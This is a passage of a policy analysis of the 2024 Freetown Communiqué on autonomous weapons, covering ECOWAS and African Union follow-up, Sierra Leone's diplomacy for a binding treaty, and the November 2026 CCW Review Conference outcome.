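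The African Union sent Alhaji Sarjoh Bah, its director of conflict management. The Union's listing of his speech, *Remarks by Dr. Alhaji Sarjoh Bah* (2024), calls the event a workshop. In published extracts from the African Union speech, he recommended that:

- ECOWAS include lethal autonomous weapons in "the ECOWAS Convention";
- African states develop a comprehensive continental position;
- Sierra Leone use its seats on the African Union's Peace and Security Council and the UN Security Council to promote regional, continental and global rules.

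He probably meant the bloc's 2006 convention on small arms and light weapons, which is already binding. According to a report from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2025), an ECOWAS official explained at the Abuja meeting that the convention requires members to prohibit arms imports unless they obtain an exemption, for example for self-defence, law enforcement or peacekeeping. The other members must certify that they do not object, and an exemption lasts one year. ECOWAS can refuse one if the weapon belongs to a banned category or could end up with armed groups.

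Adding autonomous weapons to this system would have given West Africa an enforceable rule without waiting for a global treaty. It would also have been difficult because many autonomous weapons, such as large armed drones, are not small arms. Members would probably have had to amend the convention and agree on a definition first. The communiqué does not take up the idea or mention Sierra Leone's council seats. The UN seat expired at the end of 2025.

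### The preamble

Delegates adopted the communiqué on 18 April. Conteh reports that Francess Piagie Alghali, Sierra Leone's deputy foreign minister, addressed the gathering at the adoption, but does not mention a vote or any objections. The full text, ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference* (2024), has a long preamble followed by four commitments.

The preamble says AI could support economic growth if countries develop and share it fairly, but otherwise it may deepen inequality and foster "prejudice, distrust and digital dehumanization". Campaigners use "digital dehumanization" to mean reducing people to data that a machine sorts and acts on. The delegates' central concern is that autonomous weapons could use deadly force without "meaningful human control", which they consider essential if states are to meet their ethical, legal and humanitarian duties. Meaningful human control is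 the degree of human judgement over the use of force that treaty supporters want the law to require, though governments disagree about exactly what it involves.

The delegates then apply this concern to West Africa, where they say weak international regulation of the arms trade has worsened armed conflict, terrorism and internal unrest. They expect autonomous weapons to become easy to copy and trade, including by criminal networks and armed groups. They add that without specific international rules, this spread could cause arms races, escalate conflicts and undermine the region's efforts to build peace through economic and political integration. They conclude that new binding rules, "with prohibitions and regulations", should supplement existing humanitarian, human rights and criminal law.

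The rest of the preamble links the communiqué to four earlier texts. Two are the Belén Communiqué, from a Latin American and Caribbean conference in Costa Rica, and a declaration by the Caribbean Community (CARICOM). The other two are African and date from 2021. In Resolution 473, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's human rights body, drew attention to the need for meaningful human control. The African Group, which speaks for African states in disarmament talks, called for a treaty with prohibitions and regulations to secure such control.

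In the preamble, the delegates "note" or "recall" these documents without endorsing them. They also note the UN Secretary-General's call for states to finish negotiating a treaty, but leave out his 2026 deadline, which Bio had cited the day before.

### The four commitments

The representatives first commit to supporting the "urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons, with "specific prohibitions and regulations". This is the strongest commitment in the text, since they are calling for a treaty when some governments would prefer voluntary guidelines. The wording implies that some weapons would be banned and others restricted, but the representatives do not say which. Nor do they say whether states should negotiate in the CCW, where one government can block agreement, or in the General Assembly, where a majority can decide.

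They also promise to strengthen regional cooperation and advance common positions that help the global effort towards a treaty. A state could meet this promise by joining group statements at the UN. The third commitment, to promote "constructive dialogue" with international organisations, civil society and academia, is even easier to meet, since attending another conference would be enough.

The last commitment is the most awkwardly worded. The representatives endorse "the process of working towards the emergence of a common regional position", as set out in the communiqué, and pledge to work together "towards its implementation". It is unclear whether "its" refers to the process, the position or the communiqué. The most natural reading is that West Africa still had no common position when the conference ended. Kabba had asked for more on the opening day, when he urged delegates to use their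 time in Freetown to "build a regional policy" that they could present to the world.

None of the commitments has a deadline. The text does not define an autonomous weapon, set up a body to monitor the issue or schedule another meeting, so it is hard to show that a government has failed to comply.

The most important omission from the commitments is human control. The preamble mentions "meaningful human control" three times, but the commitments never do. The government's March announcement had put control at the centre of the conference, and the African Group had made it the purpose of a treaty three years earlier. On this point, the commitments are weaker than an African text that the communiqué cites. The preamble does show what kind of treaty the delegates wanted, but a government could support a treaty with a much looser standard and still keep the promises its representative made in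 Freetown.

Several later summaries made the communiqué sound firmer than it is. Gberie told Ighobor (2024), in *Unregulated Autonomous Weapons Systems Pose Risk to Africa*, that it affirmed the region's collective support for a treaty "to prohibit autonomous weapons without meaningful human control". This wording moves human control from the preamble into the commitment and adds a specific ban that the delegates did not write. Conteh reported that the text detailed "ECOWAS's position on the use of Autonomous Weapons". Reaching Critical Will's *ECOWAS member states call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), from a disarmament group, credits the adoption to ECOWAS rather than its member states and misquotes "ethical principles" as "ethical perspectives". Stop Killer Robots' *ECOWAS states adopt Freetown Communiqué*, from the main campaign for a treaty, is closer to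 the text because it credits the states and quotes the preamble accurately.

### Who was bound, and to what

The communiqué is a political statement with no procedure for signature or ratification, and it creates no legal obligations. The formal organs of ECOWAS, above all the Authority of Heads of State and Government, set the bloc's policy. A conference of member states' representatives can carry the ECOWAS name without having that power.

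Officials in the region disagree about how far such a statement commits even the governments whose representatives adopted it. At the Abuja meeting in September 2024, officials from eleven member states argued over whether they could make a joint, non-binding pledge to a Red Cross conference. According to the ICRC, many of them insisted that their national authorities first approve any commitment, even a non-binding one, while others saw no obstacle because the pledge would not be binding. They settled on a new pledge subject to approval by their capitals. There is no sign that the Freetown communiqué went through a similar approval. This matters less if foreign ministers adopted it, because they can speak for their governments. If most delegates were experts or junior officials, the text is better evidence of their views than of national policy. A list of participants would do much to settle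 the question.

Supporters of a treaty reasonably answer much of this by describing regional conferences as a way to build a coalition before formal negotiations start. A broad text that many governments can accept may serve that purpose better than a precise one that divides them. Article 36 argues that certain states will keep blocking a treaty in the CCW, so the others need to show there are enough of them to move ahead elsewhere. At the time, it counted more than 110 states in favour of a binding instrument. Gberie adds that some ECOWAS members had not joined the CCW or taken part in the global discussions, and that the Freetown conference brought them in.

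That last benefit is the most persuasive, because the African Group had already asked for a treaty on behalf of the whole continent. The Freetown conference could add governments that understood the subject and would speak and vote for themselves. The count of supporters cannot show whether this happened, since it does not distinguish states that changed their minds after the conference from those that already agreed.

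### What followed in the region

No public record shows that any ECOWAS organ had endorsed the communiqué by early December 2026, or that members had agreed on the common position it promised. The heads of state had several opportunities to endorse it. Their first ordinary summit after Freetown took place in Abuja on 7 July 2024, according to ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2024). Bio chaired the December 2025 summit, as allAfrica's *Ecowas Cracks Down On Coups, Pushes Single Currency* reports, and the July 2026 summit in Lungi, Sierra Leone. Xinhua's *Regional leaders push peace, border stability at ECOWAS summit in Sierra Leone* (2026) covers the Lungi summit's decisions on a border dispute, terrorism and a regional brigade, but does not mention autonomous weapons. This is only weak evidence that the leaders ignored the subject, because a short news report can leave out parts of a long communiqué.

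The Abuja meeting is more significant because it brought together the officials who apply the laws of war in their own countries, including Sierra Leone, and included a session on weapons. The participants adopted nine recommendations, on matters such as arms transfers, explosive weapons in towns and digital threats in wartime. None concerned autonomous weapons, although the Freetown conference had taken place only five months earlier.

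Two developments in 2026 could revive the work. At the Lungi summit, Alghali, who had spoken at the adoption in Freetown, became ECOWAS commissioner-designate for political affairs, peace and security, the post Musah held in 2024. In August, the ECOWAS Commission and the UN's disarmament office updated their cooperation agreement to cover "emerging disarmament and arms-control challenges". ECOWAS's announcement does not mention autonomous weapons, but the agreement provides for policy development and regional consultations, both of which the communiqué's last commitment needs. But Bio has less influence than before, because Senegal's president, Bassirou Diomaye Faye, took over as chair in July, according to ECOWAS (2026).

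The African Union has gone further, though on AI in general. Two months after the Freetown Communiqué, its Peace and Security Council ordered a common African position on how humanitarian law governs AI in armed conflict, and another on AI's wider effects on peace and democracy. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2024) mentions neither Freetown nor autonomous weapons. The Council also asked for frameworks for the "responsible integration" of AI into military operations, which is in tension with a campaign for prohibitions.

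In April 2026 the African Union Peace and Security Council was still asking officials to speed up the position on peace and democracy. Its *Communiqué* (2026) supports rules in line with "principles of meaningful human control", which brings it closer to the concern in the Freetown Communiqué's preamble. Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, nevertheless urged the council to pay more attention to lethal autonomous weapons, citing the growing use of drones in African conflicts. The continental position that Sarjoh Bah had recommended still did not exist two years after his speech.

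Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger have left ECOWAS, so a common position negotiated within the bloc would leave out the three governments for which the danger from armed groups is most immediate. Their exit makes a continental position more valuable, since it would not depend on ECOWAS membership. All three are fighting armed groups of the kind the communiqué warns about, and weapons that reach such groups can cross into the coastal states. Contact has continued outside the bloc's formal structures. allAfrica's *Ecowas Leaders Resolve to Tackle Terrorism, Strengthen Regional Cooperation* (2026) reports that Burkina Faso and Mali sent representatives to a security conference in Accra that January, which Bio attended.

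## Sierra Leone's campaign for a binding treaty

Sierra Leone was already arguing for a treaty on autonomous weapons three years before the Freetown conference. Its diplomats did much of this work in Geneva, as part of a small group of like-minded states, and later also made the case at the UN General Assembly in New York.

### Why Sierra Leone took up the issue

In their 2024 interview, Ighobor asked Lansana Gberie, the ambassador who organised the conference, why Sierra Leone leads on the subject. Gberie cited the country's seats at the time on the UN and African Union security councils, and then the president's past. Bio began his career as an army officer and was among the first peacekeepers sent to Liberia during its civil war in the early 1990s. Gberie said the government understood how conflicts can destabilise a region for generations, but he did not mention Sierra Leone's own civil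 war, which began in 1991 with an attack by rebels from Liberia.

Fawundu (2025), a deputy director-general at Sierra Leone's foreign ministry, spoke for a "post-conflict nation" when he told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that illegal trade in conventional weapons and poor control of stockpiles fuel wars and undermine the rule of law. His main concern was small arms, but Bio had voiced a similar fear in Freetown about autonomous weapons.

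Gberie also warned that a new arms race would benefit weapons manufacturers and take money from peacebuilding and development. Sierra Leone is unlikely to enter such a race, but it relies heavily on foreign donors and would lose out if they moved money from aid to weapons. Gberie expected autonomous weapons to make wars easier to start, because an attacker risks fewer of its own soldiers, and to cause "flash wars" that nobody intended.

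His argument about accountability is less convincing. He compared autonomous weapons with the atomic bombs dropped on Japan, where people chose the targets and "accountability could be easily assigned". But no court tried anyone for those bombings, so knowing who gave an order is not enough to hold that person to account. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has also given an order. Accountability is harder to assign when the weapon attacks a target the commander neither intended nor could have foreseen.

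Cluster munitions made abroad have done lasting harm to African civilians. Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research group, argues in allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that African governments should remember this when they negotiate over autonomous weapons.

### From the Group of 10 to the General Assembly

Sierra Leone's most detailed position dates from 2021, when it belonged to an informal alliance called the Group of 10. *Strained missions* (Bhila 2024) traces the group to 2020, when Costa Rica, Panama and the Philippines began submitting joint papers to the CCW talks. Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador, Palestine, Peru, Sierra Leone and Uruguay then joined. Sierra Leone was the only African member.

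According to Human Rights Watch (2021), the group wanted a new CCW protocol that would ban:

- fully autonomous weapons systems;
- autonomous weapons systems designed to attack people;
- autonomous weapons systems that people cannot sufficiently predict, rely on, oversee or explain.

The ban on weapons that target people would apply however accurate the weapon was. It would prohibit systems that find and attack soldiers, but those that shoot down incoming missiles could remain legal. The group argued that a machine would struggle to recognise surrender because the body language depends on culture and human experience. It also warned that programmers would pass their own biases on to the weapons.

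By January 2024 the group had 15 members, including Nigeria. Bhila credits it with changing how states present their proposals. After its members submitted a draft protocol, some major military powers began to write their own proposals as "draft articles", which one diplomat he interviewed called "the American way of extending their hand". This was a concession on format, but the United States still opposes a binding treaty.

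The 2021 proposals are much more precise than the Freetown Communiqué, which supports "prohibitions and regulations" without naming any. Evidently, Sierra Leone either accepted a vaguer text to gain wider regional support or could not persuade its neighbours to accept a stricter one.

Article 36's *Sierra Leone Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect* notes that Sierra Leone co-sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, in December 2023. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution, a year later, led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025.

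Fawundu made his statement on 9 October 2025, five months after those consultations, when Sierra Leone chaired ECOWAS. He supported UN efforts towards a binding instrument but cited only the 2023 resolution, which he described as a path towards negotiations. This overstated the resolution, which was a request to gather opinions. He did not say whether states should negotiate in Geneva or New York.

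His one proposal that is not in the communiqué was for West African "accountability standards and operational frameworks" to govern how states buy, transfer and deploy autonomous weapons. This is close to the African Union's suggestion in Freetown that ECOWAS should regulate the weapons itself. But his proposal implies that some West African governments will acquire such weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the broad bans Sierra Leone supported in 2021. The two positions are compatible only if the frameworks are limited to systems that a treaty would leave legal.

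Sierra Leone served on the UN Security Council in 2024 and 2025. In Freetown, the African Union had urged it to use the seat to promote rules on autonomous weapons, but Fawundu's account of its disarmament work on the Council covers only small arms. Fawundu raised autonomous weapons in a separate part of the speech. Small arms were an understandable priority because they kill people in West Africa now. Sierra Leone convened an informal meeting in April 2025 on controlling weapons in countries under UN sanctions, and planned a high-level debate on small arms during its Council presidency that November.

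### Consensus in Geneva or a vote in New York

Supporters of a treaty can pursue it through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) or the UN General Assembly. A CCW protocol would need the consent of all 128 parties, including the main military powers, so the states most likely to build autonomous weapons would at least have agreed to its text. The General Assembly could open negotiations by a vote, but the main military powers may then refuse to join the treaty.

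Sierra Leone is a party to the CCW, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, and it worked through the General Assembly to help create the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons records that Sierra Leone co-sponsored the 2016 resolution that opened those negotiations and was one of 122 states to vote for the finished text. Sierra Leone ratified the treaty in September 2024, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

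The choice of forum also affects which West African states can take part. Bhila counts 63 states of the global South outside the CCW, and Gberie said that these included some ECOWAS members. All of them would have a vote in the General Assembly. Bhila nevertheless sees an advantage in consensus talks, because delegates have to understand a subject in detail before they can agree on law, whereas a government can vote for a resolution it did nothing to shape. He thinks this detailed understanding makes the resulting rules more effective, but that benefit depends on the talks producing rules.

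Gberie rejects the objection that a treaty would fail without the states that use the weapons. Under international law, he says, "accountability can be determined, whether states are parties or not". This overstates the law, because a treaty normally binds only the states that join it. States outside a treaty can still come under political pressure. Human Rights Watch argued in 2021 that the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the CCW, had influenced even the United States, which had launched only one known cluster munition strike since then. That example has been weaker since 2023, when the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine.

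### Whether existing law is enough

All sides agree that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. It requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain. In 2021 India, Russia and the United States told the CCW that these rules were sufficient. American officials have also argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians. The US position had changed little by November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, says the United States largely preferred each state to impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law.

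Human Rights Watch replies that the people who wrote the existing rules assumed that humans would apply them. Judging whether civilian harm is excessive requires someone to weigh unlike things in a particular situation, and a programmer cannot do this in advance for every case. Human Rights Watch also quotes the Red Cross's warning that, as long as governments interpret the law differently, some may build weapons that others consider illegal.

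This disagreement is a good reason to clarify the law, but clarification need not be binding. In 2021 Portugal suggested a voluntary summary of the existing rules. Several opponents of a treaty welcomed the idea, while the Philippines, Sierra Leone's partner in the Group of 10, called it a "distraction". Governments most clearly need a treaty if they want to prohibit something the present law may allow, such as a weapon that attacks soldiers accurately and without human control.

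Bhila reports that the enlarged Group of 10 treats human control as valuable in itself, whether or not a weapon can satisfy the rules on civilians. Better engineering could resolve many of the doubts about surrender or misidentification, but it would not settle the two sides' disagreement over human control.

In 1995, CCW members banned blinding lasers before they were widely used, although members disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited these weapons. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because several armed forces see them as central to future wars and would have to give up more than they did with lasers.

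### The rolling text and the count of supporters

In 2023 the CCW's members told the Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair responded with a draft called the rolling text, which the group began revising in 2024. Because the mandate left the instrument's legal status open, states could work on the text without agreeing whether it would become a treaty.

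The standard count of supporters comes from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. By 4 September 2026, the project had recorded 130 states that favoured a binding instrument in general and 76 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Of those 76, 70 were parties to the CCW, or about 55 percent of its members.

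The smaller count matters more in Geneva because it measures support for starting work on a draft. It rose quickly, from 46 states at the end of 2025 to 72 after the experts' March 2026 session and 76 in September.

The two figures do not measure the same group at different levels of commitment, because some of the 76 have never explicitly backed a binding treaty. The 76 endorsed versions of the text that existed between May 2025 and the start of the final session on 31 August 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the report the experts went on to adopt as heavily watered down.

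African states contributed to the rise. In March the African members of the CCW backed a binding instrument, and at the final session they called that Monday's draft "a sufficient foundation for negotiations". Both statements cover Sierra Leone as an African party to the CCW, so it should be among the 70. It is almost certainly also among the 130, because it co-sponsored the 2021 proposals.

Sierra Leone may have helped draft the September statement. The week before, it spoke for the African Group (2026) at an Arms Trade Treaty conference, also in Geneva, and Bhila found that the state chairing the group usually drafts its statements. This evidence is not conclusive, because groups can assign different speakers to different meetings.

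### The November 2026 Review Conference

The experts' mandate ended in 2026, so the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide what came next. On 22 October a coalition of 50 states led by Ireland had asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. According to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), seven countries, none of them African, formally proposed negotiations before the meeting: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

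The proposal had plenty of support. By the middle of the week, 98 states backed a binding instrument, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold followed how the wording changed after that:

| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
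| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the final version contains neither. States have until 2028 to elaborate the instrument. They have not decided whether it will be binding. Because they must agree by consensus, Russia or the United States can still prevent it from becoming a protocol.

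Reactions to the outcome depended on the speaker's position. Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it "a significant step forward", while Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service, reported only a "minimal consensus". Both descriptions appear in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, praised the outcome as an achievement but conceded that people could view it pessimistically. Løvold, who works with the pro-treaty group Lex International, concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to turn to another forum.

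The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, because the experts will now work on the instrument itself rather than on "elements of an instrument". But Sierra Leone had asked in Freetown for urgent negotiations, a binding instrument and specific prohibitions, and the conference agreed to none of them. Neither the Associated Press nor Løvold mentions Sierra Leone playing a part in the final bargaining.

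Taking the issue to the General Assembly now looks more attractive. The 130 supporters would be about two thirds of UN members, but fewer would probably back the move. The 47 countries behind a joint statement in September wanted negotiations "within the CCW", and some governments may support a treaty only if the major military powers take part. Sierra Leone's record on nuclear weapons suggests it would be willing to go ahead without those powers.

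### How much a small mission can do

Bhila's study is the best evidence on what it takes for a country like Sierra Leone to participate in these talks. Between May and December 2023 he interviewed ten diplomats in Geneva from ten small states, four of them African. Each was the only person at their mission who dealt with disarmament. He also observed meetings of the expert group from 2022 and reviewed recordings going back to 2017. The interviews were anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether a Sierra Leonean took part.

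All ten diplomats described a heavy workload. For each session, a delegate has to study earlier reports, prepare statements and respond to other countries' drafts, usually while covering several other weapons treaties. A delegate from an arms-producing country once asked one of the diplomats which paragraph of a report they were responsible for. The arms-producing country had divided the report among lawyers and technical experts, but the small-state diplomat had to read all of it.

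Diplomats also struggled to get help from home. Most small states have no policy on military technology to guide their diplomats, and one interviewee contrasted their position with that of delegations that bring eight experts. Diplomats who act without approval take a personal risk. One African delegate in New York received a warning from their capital after raising gender inequality in disarmament. Some governments also keep quiet about autonomous weapons in exchange for support on trade or development. Every CCW member formally has a veto, but it is much more useful to Russia than to Sierra Leone, partly because a large power risks little by blocking a text, while a poor state may soon need help from the governments it opposed.

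Small states cope with limited expertise mainly by sharing the work. Bhila found that broad blocs such as the African Group often recycle old statements because their members disagree and the chair changes. Smaller groups of informed diplomats, such as the Group of 10, can write proposals together, and outside specialists provide some of the expertise that governments lack. Sierra Leone has used both methods, joining the Group of 10 in Geneva and bringing in campaigners and lawyers for the conference in Freetown.

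Bhila lists Sierra Leone among several delegations that have earned respect for their technical depth. He does not measure that reputation or give a Sierra Leonean example, so this is modest evidence. His detailed example is Palestine, whose sole delegate argued with the American team on equal terms. It shows that one capable person can be enough to get a hearing, but also that such influence is fragile, because diplomats rotate and take their knowledge with them.

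More recent figures suggest that Sierra Leone has not been among the most active participants. Automated Decision Research recorded 49 countries speaking at the March 2026 session, for themselves or for a group, 26 of them at least five times. It names 25 of the 26, and none of those 25 is African. Russia spoke most often, but speaking often is a crude measure of influence, and a state can do useful work through a group. Still, delegations have more influence on line-by-line drafting when they are in the room and ready to respond, and a small mission lacks the resources for that.

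Sierra Leone can therefore realistically influence only the earlier stages of treaty-making, where it has proposed ideas, recruited neighbours and added its name to a majority. Its diplomats, however skilled, could not have made Russia accept the word "negotiate" in November 2026.

### Bio's call on frontier AI

According to his office, Bio called that same month for cooperation on the security of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and repeated the demand he had made in Freetown for a greater African voice. African governments have less bargaining power in this field because a few American and Chinese companies develop the leading systems.
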